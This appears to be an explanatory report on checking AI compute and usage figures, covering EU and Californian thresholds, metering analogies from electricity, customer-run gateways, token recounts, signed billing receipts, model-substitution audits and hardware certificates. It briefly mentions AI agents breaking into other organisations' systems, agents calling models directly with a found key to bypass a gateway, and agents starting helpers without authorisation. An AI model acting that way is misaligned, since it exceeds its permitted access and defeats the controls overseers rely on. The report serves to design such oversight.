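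In the autumn, the office examined incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a news report. The Commission later asked both companies for further details, including the number of incidents. In early December it was still assessing their replies, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month.

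None of these accounts mentions a request for evidence to support a compute figure. But Mätzler reports that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk, so a provider near the threshold should be ready to show its calculation.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute use.

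### California and the states that followed it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its threshold is $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This list does not mention generating synthetic data, so a developer may calculate different totals for the same model in California and the EU.

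SB 53 also has no counterpart to the EU's estimation formulas or its error margin. In the 90-day example, a 30 percent error could raise the total from $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ to about $1.01 \times 10^{26}$, so a model far above the EU threshold could fall on either side of California's.

Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers need not state the model's training compute in any of these documents. Whether the law applies depends on a calculation that the developer makes and need not show to anyone. MoFo (2025), another law firm, explains that the larger developers face civil penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation, enforced by the state's Attorney General,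 and that the law also protects whistleblowers.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It uses the same compute threshold, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted a third law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and describes their common focus as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

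Critics of SB 53 object that the state has no routine way to check compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It describes a division of labour in which companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims.

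The two descriptions are compatible because having the power to question a claim is different from checking claims regularly. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They also say that the choice of which companies the law should cover will help shape how it works.

California has begun to add outside checks. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state's legislature passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state unveiled proposals that include independent monitors inside AI laboratories. A monitor with access to training logs could check utilisation and token counts, the inputs that are hardest for outsiders to obtain.

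The United States once had a federal reporting duty as well. President Biden's October 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to require reports on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least $10^{20}$ operations per second, about four times that of the 25,000 chips in the example. The cluster reports would have let officials compare computing capacity with the figures for individual models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress is now considering several bills that would create a federal regulator for advanced AI, and that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

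### The case for relying on developers

Defenders of these laws can reply that only developers have the data. A developer has to plan and pay for its compute, so it already keeps the records used in the formulas, while the Commission had to guess utilisation when it made its own estimates from published documents. The Commission chose training compute partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily. An authority that insisted on its own measurements would have no figure until it could make them.

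The error margin also matters to few companies. If the developer in the 90-day example were wrong by 30 percent, its total would still be at least $5.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than five times the EU threshold, and its duties under the AI Act would be the same. Only developers close to a threshold have much to gain from a low estimate. Even then, they may not avoid the duties, because the Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, even if its compute is below $10^{25}$ FLOP. If a provider fails to give a required notification, its duties still run from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine it for the omission.

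Liability is the other defence, and it is much stronger in the EU than in California. A company with an annual turnover of 10 billion euros risks a fine of up to 300 million. If it expects a 5 percent chance that the Commission will discover a false answer and impose the maximum, the expected cost is 15 million euros. At the same odds, the expected cost of a single maximum penalty of 1 million dollars in California is 50,000 dollars. A large developer might save far more than that by staying outside the law's scope, although a scandal could cost it much more than the penalty.

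These calculations depend on the chance of discovery, and nobody has a good estimate of it for compute figures. At present, regulators are probably most likely to learn of a false or missing figure from insiders. A large training run involves many engineers who would know roughly how many chips they used and for how long, and the AI Office now has a reporting tool for whistleblowers. But an engineer who knows the length of the run may not know what the company left out of the total, or that it reported nothing to the regulator.

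## The case for metering outside the reporting party's control

Electricity suppliers bill customers for their consumption, but the law restricts which meters they may use, and a customer who doubts a reading can have someone else test the meter. Customers can therefore find out that a supplier has overstated their consumption without waiting for a whistleblower. The equivalent for AI agents would be an instrument that the reporting party doesn't control.

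Copies of the provider's token count repeat its errors, but two meters that fail for unrelated reasons rarely agree on a wrong figure. If each misreads one bill in 100, both will misread the same bill about once in 10,000, and even then they are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount. When the meters disagree, the relying party knows which bill to investigate, though not which meter is wrong.

### How the law controls a meter

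Legal metrology is the body of law on measurements used in trade, safety and other regulated matters. In *National metrology systems* (2020), a guide for governments, the International Organization of Legal Metrology explains that buyers need these laws because sellers, manufacturers and importers are responsible for measuring most products, and buyers generally know too little about the process to judge the result. The organisation recommends making it an offence to bias an instrument or to remove a seal without authority.

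In Britain, a billing meter usually needs both type approval and certification. For type approval, a laboratory tests the design, often on a prototype, under all working conditions. Certification confirms that the finished meters are accurate and identical to the approved model. Nationally approved meters may read at most 2.5 percent too high or 3.5 percent too low throughout their working life, according to the National Measurement and Regulation Office's *Electricity Meters* (2015). Business customers can agree in writing to do without certification, but according to the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *National regulation* page, nobody can waive type approval.

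A customer who still distrusts the meter can ask the supplier for an independent test, which the Office for Product Safety and Standards describes in its *Electricity meters* guidance. An examiner inspects the meter in place while someone from the supplier watches, then takes it to an approved laboratory. Both sides receive a report of how far the meter is outside the limits and, if possible, for how long. The test is free, but the supplier may charge the customer for organising it if the meter is accurate. Under *Use etc. of Electricity Meters* (2001), part of the Electricity Act, neither side may remove or alter a disputed meter without the examiner's approval until they settle the dispute or the examiner has tested it.

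Examiners tested 2,345 disputed electricity meters between 2003 and 2014 and found 93 percent of them accurate and correctly installed, while 55 were wrong by more than 5 percent. The National Measurement Office's *Gas Meters* (2012) reports that 77 percent of 1,865 disputed domestic gas meters were accurate. Neither figure describes meters in general, because people ask for a test only when they suspect a fault. But the electricity results suggest that the right to a test helps honest sellers too, since it settles disputes in which customers would otherwise have to take the seller's word.

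An AI contract could copy the freeze on disputed meters. Once a customer challenges a bill, the provider would have to preserve the logs and the version of the counting software used to produce it. An examiner could then run text of known length through that software and compare its count with the known length.

### Check meters and the network balance

Some large sites have a second electricity meter, called a check meter, on the same circuit as the main one. Elexon, which works out how much electricity each British supplier has to pay for, explains how to compare the two readings in *CP1302 Attachment* (2009), a marked-up revision of its procedures. The company that collects the data must investigate if the readings differ by more than 1.5 times the accuracy limit for each meter. If that limit is 1 percent, the company must investigate any difference above 1.5 percent.

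The same procedure includes a check that needs no second meter. A small three-phase connection with 100-amp fuses can carry about 76 kilowatts, or 38 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in half an hour, so a reading far above that has to be wrong.

Fitting a check meter in every home would be expensive. A network balance instead compares one measurement of the energy entering an area with the sum of the customers' meters. The unexplained gap $G$ is

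$$G = E - L - \sum_i m_i$$

where $E$ is the energy that entered, $L$ is the expected loss in the wires and each $m_i$ is one customer's reading. Suppose 1,000 kWh enter a street, engineers expect to lose 60, and four customers' meters show 300, 250, 200 and 150. The meters add up to 900, which leaves 40 kWh unexplained.

The balance reveals the 40 kWh gap but doesn't identify its cause or the person responsible. Someone may have taken the electricity through an illegal connection, the meter showing 150 may have needed to show 190, or the wires may have lost 100 kWh instead of 60. Even meters within the legal error limit could account for most of the gap, because if all four read 3.5 percent too low, the customers used about 933 kWh rather than 900.

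Adding meters at intermediate points narrows the search. Suppose the first two customers are on a northern branch that received 585 kWh, and the other two are on a southern branch that received 415 kWh. With losses of 6 percent, the northern branch should have delivered about 550 kWh, which matches its customers' meters. The southern branch should have delivered about 390 kWh, but its customers' meters show 350 kWh, so the whole gap is on the southern branch.

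Britain runs this balance for 14 regions and divides the gap among suppliers. Ofgem's *Energy price cap methodology* (2025), a consultation by the energy regulator, describes a correction factor that scales suppliers' estimated volumes up or down until they match the energy that entered the region. In the street example, the factor would be 940 / 900, or about 1.044, so a customer who used 300 kWh would be counted as using 313. Every supplier in a region gets the same factor in a given half-hour, and no supplier can change it much by keeping better records, so honest parties pay for part of the error or theft.

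The gap has grown. The supplier OVO told an industry workgroup that the average correction had risen from about zero to more than 1.5 percent since Britain introduced its domestic price cap (Elexon, *Issue 119 Workgroup Meeting 4*, 2026). The workgroup did not establish how much of this was theft. Ofgem lists other possible causes, including outdated assumptions about when people use electricity, faulty meters and underestimated losses in the wires.

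*Final AUG Statement 2024 2025* (2024) forecasts 7,761 gigawatt-hours of unidentified gas in a year and attributes 6,362 of them, about 82 percent, to theft. Breaking that total down by cause requires further estimates, because a balance on its own gives only the total.

The meter at the boundary can also be wrong. Elexon's *Update on investigations into Settlement errors at two GSP groups* describes two sites, in London and the south-east, where someone had connected a boundary meter in reverse, so it recorded energy entering the region as energy leaving it. Elexon estimated the combined effect at about £117.5 million, and one of the errors went back further than the usual 14 months for correcting bills. Monitoring of regional totals had revealed a problem, but inspectors had to visit the sites to find the cause.

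### A gateway that the customer runs

For model calls, the closest equivalent to a customer-controlled meter is a gateway run by the relying party. It records when each call started, which agent made it, which model the agent requested, and the text sent and received. A gateway matters most when a company buys a finished agent from a vendor, because the vendor controls the harness and its log.

The gateway also needs protection against bypass and tampering by the agent. The gateway should hold the key to the provider's account, because an agent with the key could call the model directly. The company's network should block other routes to the provider. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends placing cost controls at the gateway, outside the agent's control loop, so that a manipulated prompt can't cause the agent to get around its budget.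 The meter should be separate for the same reason, since an agent that can edit the gateway's settings or records is again reporting on itself.

In the earlier example, where 10 of an agent's 200 calls broke off without a usage report, the gateway would have a complete record of what the agent sent in those 10 calls. If each call contained 50,000 input tokens at 2 dollars per million, the input for all 10 would cost at most 1 dollar. The gateway would also have any text that arrived before the connection failed. It could not count hidden reasoning or text that the provider generated but never delivered, so its figure for the output would be a minimum.

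### Recounting the text

A given version of a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, always divides the same text the same way, so a customer who has the text and the provider's published tokenizer can repeat the count. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, built this check into a tool for auditing third-party gateways. They counted tokens locally, compared the result with the figure on the gateway's console, and checked the charge against the gateway's published prices.

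They calculate the expected cost of a call as

$$C = (n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{cached}})\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{cached}}\,p_{\text{cached}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$, $n_{\text{cached}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input, cached input and output tokens, and each $p$ is the corresponding price. Take a call with 20,000 input tokens, 15,000 of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens. At 2 dollars per million for fresh input, 0.20 for cached input and 10 for output, it costs 2.3 cents. If the seller ignores the cache, the same call costs 5 cents. Both bills are consistent with a perfect recount of the text.

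The customer can't see which tokens the provider had in its cache. When Lin and colleagues tested long conversations, they had to rely on the cached-token counts returned with each response. A gateway can measure how much of a request repeats the beginning of an earlier one, which sets an upper limit on how many tokens could have come from the cache. If 15,000 tokens repeat and the provider reports none as cached, the customer has reason to ask why, though the cached text may have expired.

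A recount also requires the exact text that the provider processed. Providers may add markers between messages or convert tool descriptions into their own format, which adds tokens the customer didn't write. A tolerance like the one for check meters would allow for this. The customer could first measure the usual difference on a few hundred calls, then investigate only calls that fall well outside it. If a provider doesn't publish its tokenizer and offers only a counting service, both counts come from the provider, but the customer could still catch an invoice that doesn't match the service's count.

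Hidden reasoning is a much larger obstacle because a recount covers only the visible answer. Subtracting that count from the billed output shows how many reasoning tokens the provider is charging for, but not whether the model produced them.

The duration of a call puts a rough limit on how many tokens it could have generated. If a model generates at most 150 tokens per second, a 10-second call should not have produced more than 1,500, so a charge for 3,300 needs an explanation. This test fails if the provider runs several lines of reasoning in parallel, and it will not catch a modest overstatement on a slow call.

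### Counting actions where they take effect

Action budgets are easier to meter because most of the actions that matter leave records elsewhere that don't depend on the agent's account of its work. A bank's ledger shows payments, a mail server's log shows the messages it accepted, and a code repository's history shows the changes it received.

A harness log can differ from the receiving system's records even when nobody has falsified it. Suppose an agent is allowed to send 40 emails, and the harness records 40 successful sends and 3 that timed out and that the agent retried. If the mail server had accepted those 3 messages before the connection failed, it delivered 43 emails, and three customers received the same email twice. The harness missed the duplicates because it counted only the sends that the server confirmed. A budget meant to protect the recipients should use the server's count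 of accepted messages.

External metering requires the agent to have its own account on each system. If it shares an employee's mailbox or bank login, the records will mix the agent's actions with the employee's. The agent must also be unable to delete or alter the records, so it can't have administrator rights on the system that counts its actions.

The budget also has to define an action in the other system's terms. An agent may upload 10 changes to a repository in one operation, which the repository could record as one event or as 10. A card payment may appear first as a provisional amount and days later as a different final one, so a daily spending limit has to specify which figure counts. Some actions leave no outside record. If an agent reads a file on the machine where it runs, the only record may be in the harness or the operating system. Many services also keep detailed records of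 changes but not of reads.

### Balancing agents against the invoice

A company that meters its own calls can run the equivalent of a network balance by comparing its agents' total calls with the provider's invoice. Suppose three agents made 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 calls in a month, and the invoice lists 6,240. The extra 240 calls might come from software that retried failed requests after they had passed the gateway, someone using the company's key elsewhere, or a provider error.

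Giving each agent its own key would show where the gap arises, as the intermediate meters in the street do. If the invoice lists 3,000, 2,230 and 1,010 calls for the three keys, almost the whole gap is on the second agent's key. The company might discover that a developer had copied that key into a test program. The two records may have counted the other 10 calls in different months.

Calls aren't lost in transmission as electricity is, so the expected gap is close to zero and a difference of 4 percent stands out. It might not in electricity, where losses and corrections together ranged from 5.6 percent of energy in South Wales to 14.2 percent in southern Scotland in OVO's figures for 2024. For tokens, the unverifiable part is far larger than in either case. If the company recounts 2 million visible output tokens and is billed for 60 million, the other 58 million are hidden reasoning, padding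 or both. The balance is therefore a precise check on the number of calls but a very weak one on output tokens.

The company could estimate how much reasoning to expect from earlier invoices, but any padding in those invoices would inflate the estimate. Electricity networks face the same problem. Elexon's *Issue 119 Workgroup Meeting 1 Summary* (2025) explains that if records understate the energy that entered a region, the loss factors calculated from them will be too low, and nobody can correct those factors retrospectively. The workgroup later agreed that the standard loss factors should include theft and similar losses, so long-standing theft gradually becomes part of the expected loss.

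Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. OVO's slides in Elexon's meeting papers describe a housing estate whose solar panels export as much over a year as the homes import. The annual loss model shows zero flow, although the wires lose energy in both directions. An invoice that omits 200 genuine calls and adds 200 invented ones will likewise match the gateway's total, but the company may be overpaying if the calls have different prices. Comparing the records hour by hour, or call by call where the invoice allows it, makes such cancellation much less likely.

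### Attribution when agents delegate to other agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, so a company needs to know whose budget each call belongs to. For the website repair, one agent might coordinate the work and a second might write the code and start a third to run tests. If all three share a key, the invoice shows only their combined total. Adding up the agents' own reports can count the same tokens more than once. Suppose the coordinator uses 100,000 tokens, the coder 300,000 and the tester 600,000. If each agent reports its own use plus that of every agent below it, they report 1 million, 900,000 and 600,000 tokens. Those reports add up to 2.5 million tokens, although the agents used only 1 million.

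Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose protocols that would link each model call to the agent that made it. Every agent has a cryptographic identity, and each usage record lists the agent, its session, the model and provider, the time, and the input and output token counts. The record also includes the delegation chain, which runs from the agent that received the original task to the one that made the call, and a signature that covers the whole record.

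With such records, the company can count each call once and still total any agent's usage. The tester's 600,000 tokens count towards the budgets of the coordinator, the coder and the tester, because all three are in the chain, but only once towards the company's bill. Zou and colleagues also let an agent pass on only permissions it has, and they cap the chain's length. If an agent starts helpers without authorisation, their calls will lack a valid chain.

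The customer's own software can supply the identities, the session, the time and the delegation chain, and it can recount the visible tokens. If the model's reasoning is hidden, the provider has to supply the rest of the output count, and only the provider knows for certain which model answered. The signature shows who recorded the numbers and that nobody has changed them since, but not whether the count was padded before it was signed.

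The record would also need more detail before a company could use it to check a bill. Zou and colleagues list one field for input tokens and one for output tokens. They don't list cached input separately, although it affects the price, or hidden reasoning, which any dispute is likely to concern. They also include no identifier from the provider, so the company would have to match records to the invoice by time and size. These omissions are understandable because the paper describes an architecture, covers token tracing only in outline, and leaves performance tests and formal security proofs to later work.

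The independence of the records depends on who runs the kernel, Zou and colleagues' term for the component that signs them. The kernel holds the agent's key, and they assume that an attacker who controls the agent cannot control the kernel. That protects the records from a manipulated agent, but if the vendor that bills for the agent also runs the kernel, the customer still has only the vendor's own measurements. The design also relies on a central registry of identities, and anyone who stole its master key could create agents that every participant would trust.

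### Third-party gateways and calls that bypass the meter

Many companies rent a gateway instead of running one. The gateway's seller usually also bills for model usage, so it is a reporting party with the same reason to overstate usage as a model provider. Lin and colleagues tested 10 commercial gateways and found cases of silent model substitution and of charges that didn't match announced prices. To recount usage, a customer needs its own copy of the requests and responses, which it should keep on its own machines.

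A gateway has drawbacks too. It adds a short delay to each call and collects confidential text in one place, where it could be stolen. If it fails, the company must either stop its agents or let them run unmetered. A small customer may reasonably decide that this is too much trouble for a monthly bill of a few hundred dollars. A company with many agents often already has a gateway to block calls once an agent reaches its cap, so the added cost of using it as a meter is mostly storage.

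A gateway can't measure a call that doesn't pass through it. If an agent finds a provider key in a file and calls the model directly, the gateway doesn't record the call, but the invoice includes it and the monthly balance shows a gap. If the key belongs to someone else's account, the call appears in neither record. An electricity network detects unmetered connections because all the energy enters through points the network measures. An AI customer has no such boundary around the models its agents can reach, unless it controls the agents' internet connection. A regulator applying the same balance to data centres would first have to know where all the relevant chips are.

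## The case for signed receipts and proofs of computation

No one can independently confirm a charge for 3,000 hidden reasoning tokens from the customer's gateway or by reviewing the provider's logs later, and estimates of the token count are too rough to settle a dispute. Supporters of signed receipts and proofs of computation argue that only evidence from the computation itself can confirm the charge, and that the provider must be unable to alter that evidence later or produce it without doing the work.

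### Signatures, commitments and proofs

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check the signature. A provider that signs a receipt for 3,000 tokens can't later deny having reported that number, though the number itself may be false.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The provider combines a record $m$ with a random string $r$ and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint:

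$$c = \text{Hash}(m \,\|\, r)$$

The provider hands over the fingerprint $c$ and keeps the record. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the record, and the provider can't find a different record that matches it. An auditor can therefore make the provider commit to its evidence before the provider knows whether anyone will ask to see it.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a fingerprint of the software loaded at launch. This signed statement is called an attestation. A customer who knows the fingerprint of an honest token counter can compare it with the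 attestation to check that the provider started that program unaltered.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that someone ran a stated program correctly on inputs they keep secret. In principle, a provider could prove that its model generated 3,000 tokens without revealing the model or the text. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation, but creating it takes far more. Guo and colleagues add that existing zero-knowledge systems restrict language models to whole-number arithmetic, which modern AI chips handle inefficiently.

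### How TokenProv links a bill to an instruction

In TokenProv, the billing protocol that Du and colleagues propose, the user first signs an authorisation containing a request number, a commitment to the private input, and the user's policy. The policy sets budget limits and pricing rules, lists the permitted models and providers, and states which outcomes the user will pay for.

The harness gives each call, including each retry, its own identifier. When the harness passes a call to the broker, it signs a record of the handoff, which the broker checks and also signs. The broker and the provider do the same when the broker passes the call to the provider. This second record names the model and the price list, so neither company can change them after the model has run. Both parties to each handoff keep a copy of the record.

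After the call, the provider signs a receipt that records the charge and how the call ended. The receipt lists separate counts for fresh input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and output. When the whole request is complete, the broker and the harness sign the total and enter it in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The ledger rejects a second settlement for the same request.

An auditor may select the request at random, or the user may challenge the bill. The auditor collects the receipts and any handoffs that the parties have kept, then checks that every call the provider accepted has exactly one receipt. If $N(c)$ is the number of receipts for call $c$, the rule is

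$$N(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the provider accepted call } c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The auditor then recalculates the bill from the charges $b_i$ for billable calls and any permitted extra fees $f_j$:

$$B^{*} = \sum_i b_i + \sum_j f_j$$

The bill passes only if $B^{*}$ equals both the broker's total and the charge on the user's own copy.

The matching rule covers calls that fail after the provider accepts them. For the 10 interrupted calls in the earlier example, the provider would owe a receipt for each one it had accepted, and the customer's signed policy would determine which of those were billable.

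### A receipt counted twice

The matching rule catches the broker described earlier, who submits one genuine receipt twice and leaves out another. Suppose a user authorises two calls, one to draft a summary for 30 cents and one to check it for 10 cents, and the broker submits the draft's receipt twice and omits the receipt for the check.

| Call | Calls the provider accepted | Receipts in an honest bill | Receipts in the broker's bill |
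|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 30 cents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Check, 10 cents | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total charge | | 40 cents | 60 cents |

One-to-one matching exposes both errors. The draft has two receipts for one accepted call, and the check has none.

A search for repeated identifiers would have found the duplicate. To find the omission, the auditor needs the handoff for the second call, which the broker signed and the provider kept a copy of. Omissions matter even when they don't raise the price, because a broker could use one to hide that an agent had exceeded its limit on attempts.

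Du and colleagues tested the protocol against an attacker who could re-sign altered records with the harness's and the broker's keys, and in some tests the provider's. In 100 episodes of 16 attempts each, the auditor rejected all 1,600 false bills. A simpler scheme that authenticated each record separately accepted the first false bill in every episode. Another version that checked handoffs and matched receipts also rejected all 1,600, so those two checks probably provide most of the protection.

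### What the receipts and proofs cost

With signed receipts, five open models handled between 94.4 and 107.4 percent as many requests per second as they did without the protocol. The figures above 100 reflect variation between runs on shared chips, since extra record-keeping can't make a model faster. The protocol added 54 to 66 milliseconds of work while a request was running. On the smallest model, each request's eight model calls took about 19 seconds in total, so the added work was roughly a third of 1 percent. Because Du and colleagues ran all the parties' software on one server, the figures exclude delays between different companies' networks. Storage was more noticeable, at about 140 kilobytes of evidence per request, or roughly 140 gigabytes for a million requests.

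Proofs take more time than receipts. In a separate test, each proof took about 148 milliseconds to generate and 15 milliseconds to check. When the provider generated proofs immediately for a request with eight calls, the protocol took 1.20 seconds before settlement. When the provider only committed to the necessary data and left the proofs for a later audit, that time fell to 8.65 milliseconds.

Deferring proofs hardly changes the total work, which was 1.32 seconds with immediate proofs and 1.34 seconds with deferred ones. The provider saves work only on requests that nobody audits. If auditors check 10 percent of requests, proving and checking take about 0.124 seconds per request on average, compared with 1.25 seconds if they check all of them.

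The commitment in each receipt fixes the data before the provider learns which requests the auditor will choose, so the provider cannot use the delay to invent evidence.

### Proof of a charge and proof of a model run

The proofs that Du and colleagues tested show that the charge equals the token counts in the provider's committed data multiplied by the agreed prices, but not that a model generated those tokens. If the provider committed to a count of 3,000 when the true number was 1,000, the billing arithmetic would still be correct.

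TokenProv's full design closes this gap by also requiring evidence of the model run, either from a trusted execution environment or from a wider proof. The tests did not include this evidence. The one test that used protected hardware isolated the signing key, which added about 0.2 milliseconds per receipt, but ran the token accounting on the ordinary part of the machine.

If a provider charges for 3,000 reasoning tokens, a commitment to the hidden text would be stronger evidence than a signed count, because the provider would need 3,000 tokens of actual text to commit to. Guo and colleagues point out that a cheaper model could still have written that text. The table shows what each kind of evidence would establish about the charge.

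| Evidence | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | The provider reported 3,000 tokens for this call | The count, the charge and the model |
| Proof of the charge | The reported count and agreed prices give the billed amount | The count and the model |
| Commitment to the reasoning text, checked by an auditor | The text contains 3,000 tokens | The model that wrote it |
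| Proof of the model run | The specified model generated 3,000 tokens from this input | Whether the task needed so many |

A bill can pass even the last check and still include calls that repeat earlier work.

### How IMMACULATE checks which model ran

Running the model again and comparing the answers is an unreliable check, because two honest runs can produce different text. Chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, which can slightly change the result. That small difference can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then diverge because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

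IMMACULATE, Guo and colleagues' audit system, makes the second run use the same tokens as the first. The provider publishes a commitment to a high-precision reference version of its model. When the deployed model answers a request, the provider records its logits, the scores it used to choose each token, and returns a commitment to them with the answer. If the auditor asks for a proof, the provider runs the reference model on the same tokens and proves how far apart the two sets of scores are at each step. The auditor receives the logit distance distribution, which shows how often small and large differences occurred, but doesn't see the model or the scores.

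One measure of the difference is total variation distance. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the two versions give to token $i$, it is

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The reference model gives them probabilities of 68 and 32 percent, and the deployed model gives them 70 and 30, so the distance between the models is 0.02. A cheaper model that gave each token 50 percent would be 0.18 from the reference. The auditor marks a response as suspicious if the distance exceeds a limit such as 0.1 for too many of its tokens.

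When the researchers ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as advertised, about 2 tokens in 10,000 exceeded 0.1. The count rose to about 170 when they ran it at lower numerical precision, and to about 1,100 when they substituted the 8-billion-parameter version. Individual responses vary around these averages, which helps explain the low detection rate for reduced precision given earlier.

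The proof also checks that the reported token count matches the recorded choices. A provider that padded the count would therefore have to add choices to the record. The scores behind those added choices would differ from the reference model's unless that model could plausibly have generated the same tokens.

Routine recording reduced throughput by 0.3 to 1 percent in the four models tested. Proving an audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the original answer, so the proof for a 10-second answer would take between about 67 minutes and two and a half hours. At the slower rate, 3,000 proofs would take as long as 2.7 million ordinary requests. That is 0.27 percent of the workload of a provider that handles a billion requests a day, but nine times the workload of one that handles 300,000. The method therefore suits large providers better, although these ratios are only a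 rough guide to cost because the proofs run on ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

IMMACULATE also assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10 percent of requests. Guo and colleagues reason that cheating on only a few would not be profitable. By the sample-size formula given earlier, catching a provider that cheats on one request in a thousand would take about 100 times as many checks. The assumption is weakest when a provider can profit from inflating a few expensive calls. An auditor could send more expensive requests of its own, but that would make the audit cost more.

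The published commitment also doesn't show that the reference model is the one the provider advertises. It ties the provider to one model, which the auditor knows only by its fingerprint. TokenProv would let an outside body the user trusts certify that fingerprint. Although IMMACULATE doesn't require special AI chips, its prototype created proofs inside a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor, so its results still depended on a chip maker.

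### Metering inside protected hardware

A provider could avoid separate proofs by running both the model and the token counter in a trusted execution environment. The hardware would attest to the software at startup, and the counter would sign each receipt with a key the operator couldn't reach. The customer or an auditor would first have to inspect the software, because attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it counts correctly.

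Protected hardware no longer slows models much. On a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns of about 1 to 3 percent when generating answers with well-configured software, and 30 to 40 percent with unsuitable settings. Training on all eight chips was 10 to 13 percent slower. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports slowdowns of 1 to 7.5 percent for one large model on the newer B300 chips. Both sets of tests measured speed. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, assumed the hardware was secure.

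NVIDIA's documentation shows that this protection now extends to jobs using several AI chips, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) said in April that it did not yet do so. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists multi-chip modes for the H100, H200 and B200. According to NVIDIA, the H100 and H200 mode covers eight chips but leaves the fast links between them unencrypted, while the B200 and B300 encrypt those links. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that protects 72 chips in one rack as a single unit.

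Eight chips are enough for many model calls. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters on four chips. Training is harder to cover because the 25,000 chips in the earlier training example would fill nearly 350 of the new racks, and a regulator would need a way to combine evidence from all those racks.

### Certificates for a whole data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes workload certificates, which are signed statements from the chips about what code and data produced a model or an answer. A certificate could also record how much computation the job used.

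When loading a job, a developer would declare whether it was training or inference and where in memory the chips would hold the model and data. System software that the developer couldn't replace would check this declaration against the code and data the chips processed. A developer could try to evade the check by encoding a prohibited model to look like harmless output, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved problem. A limited version of the certificates is already available as open-source software.

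A developer might also delete a certificate. Each chip could therefore keep a secure count of the certificates it had issued. If the count stood at 50 and the developer handed over 49, the regulator would know one was missing. Another safeguard is compute accounting, which checks that declared work adds up to the full capacity of the known chips. If 1,000 chips ran continuously for 30 days, they supplied 720,000 chip-hours. Certificates for 600,000 chip-hours would leave 120,000 unexplained.

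With these records, a regulator could calculate training compute without the developer's estimate of utilisation. Someone would still have to decide which jobs count towards the total under rules such as the EU's.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the checks in a second processor. This guarantee processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, with access to all the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. The guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records into one signed claim, such as that a model's training used less than $10^{25}$ operations, without revealing the exact figure. They could also support the broader claim that nobody had trained any model above a threshold on that group of chips.

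If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key and could also permanently disable the AI chip. The owner or a group of governments could program the device to enforce rules, such as blocking unlicensed large training runs. Petrie and colleagues keep enforcement optional. A regulator that only needs to confirm a compute figure doesn't need a device that can shut down a data centre, and many governments would be reluctant to accept a device with that power.

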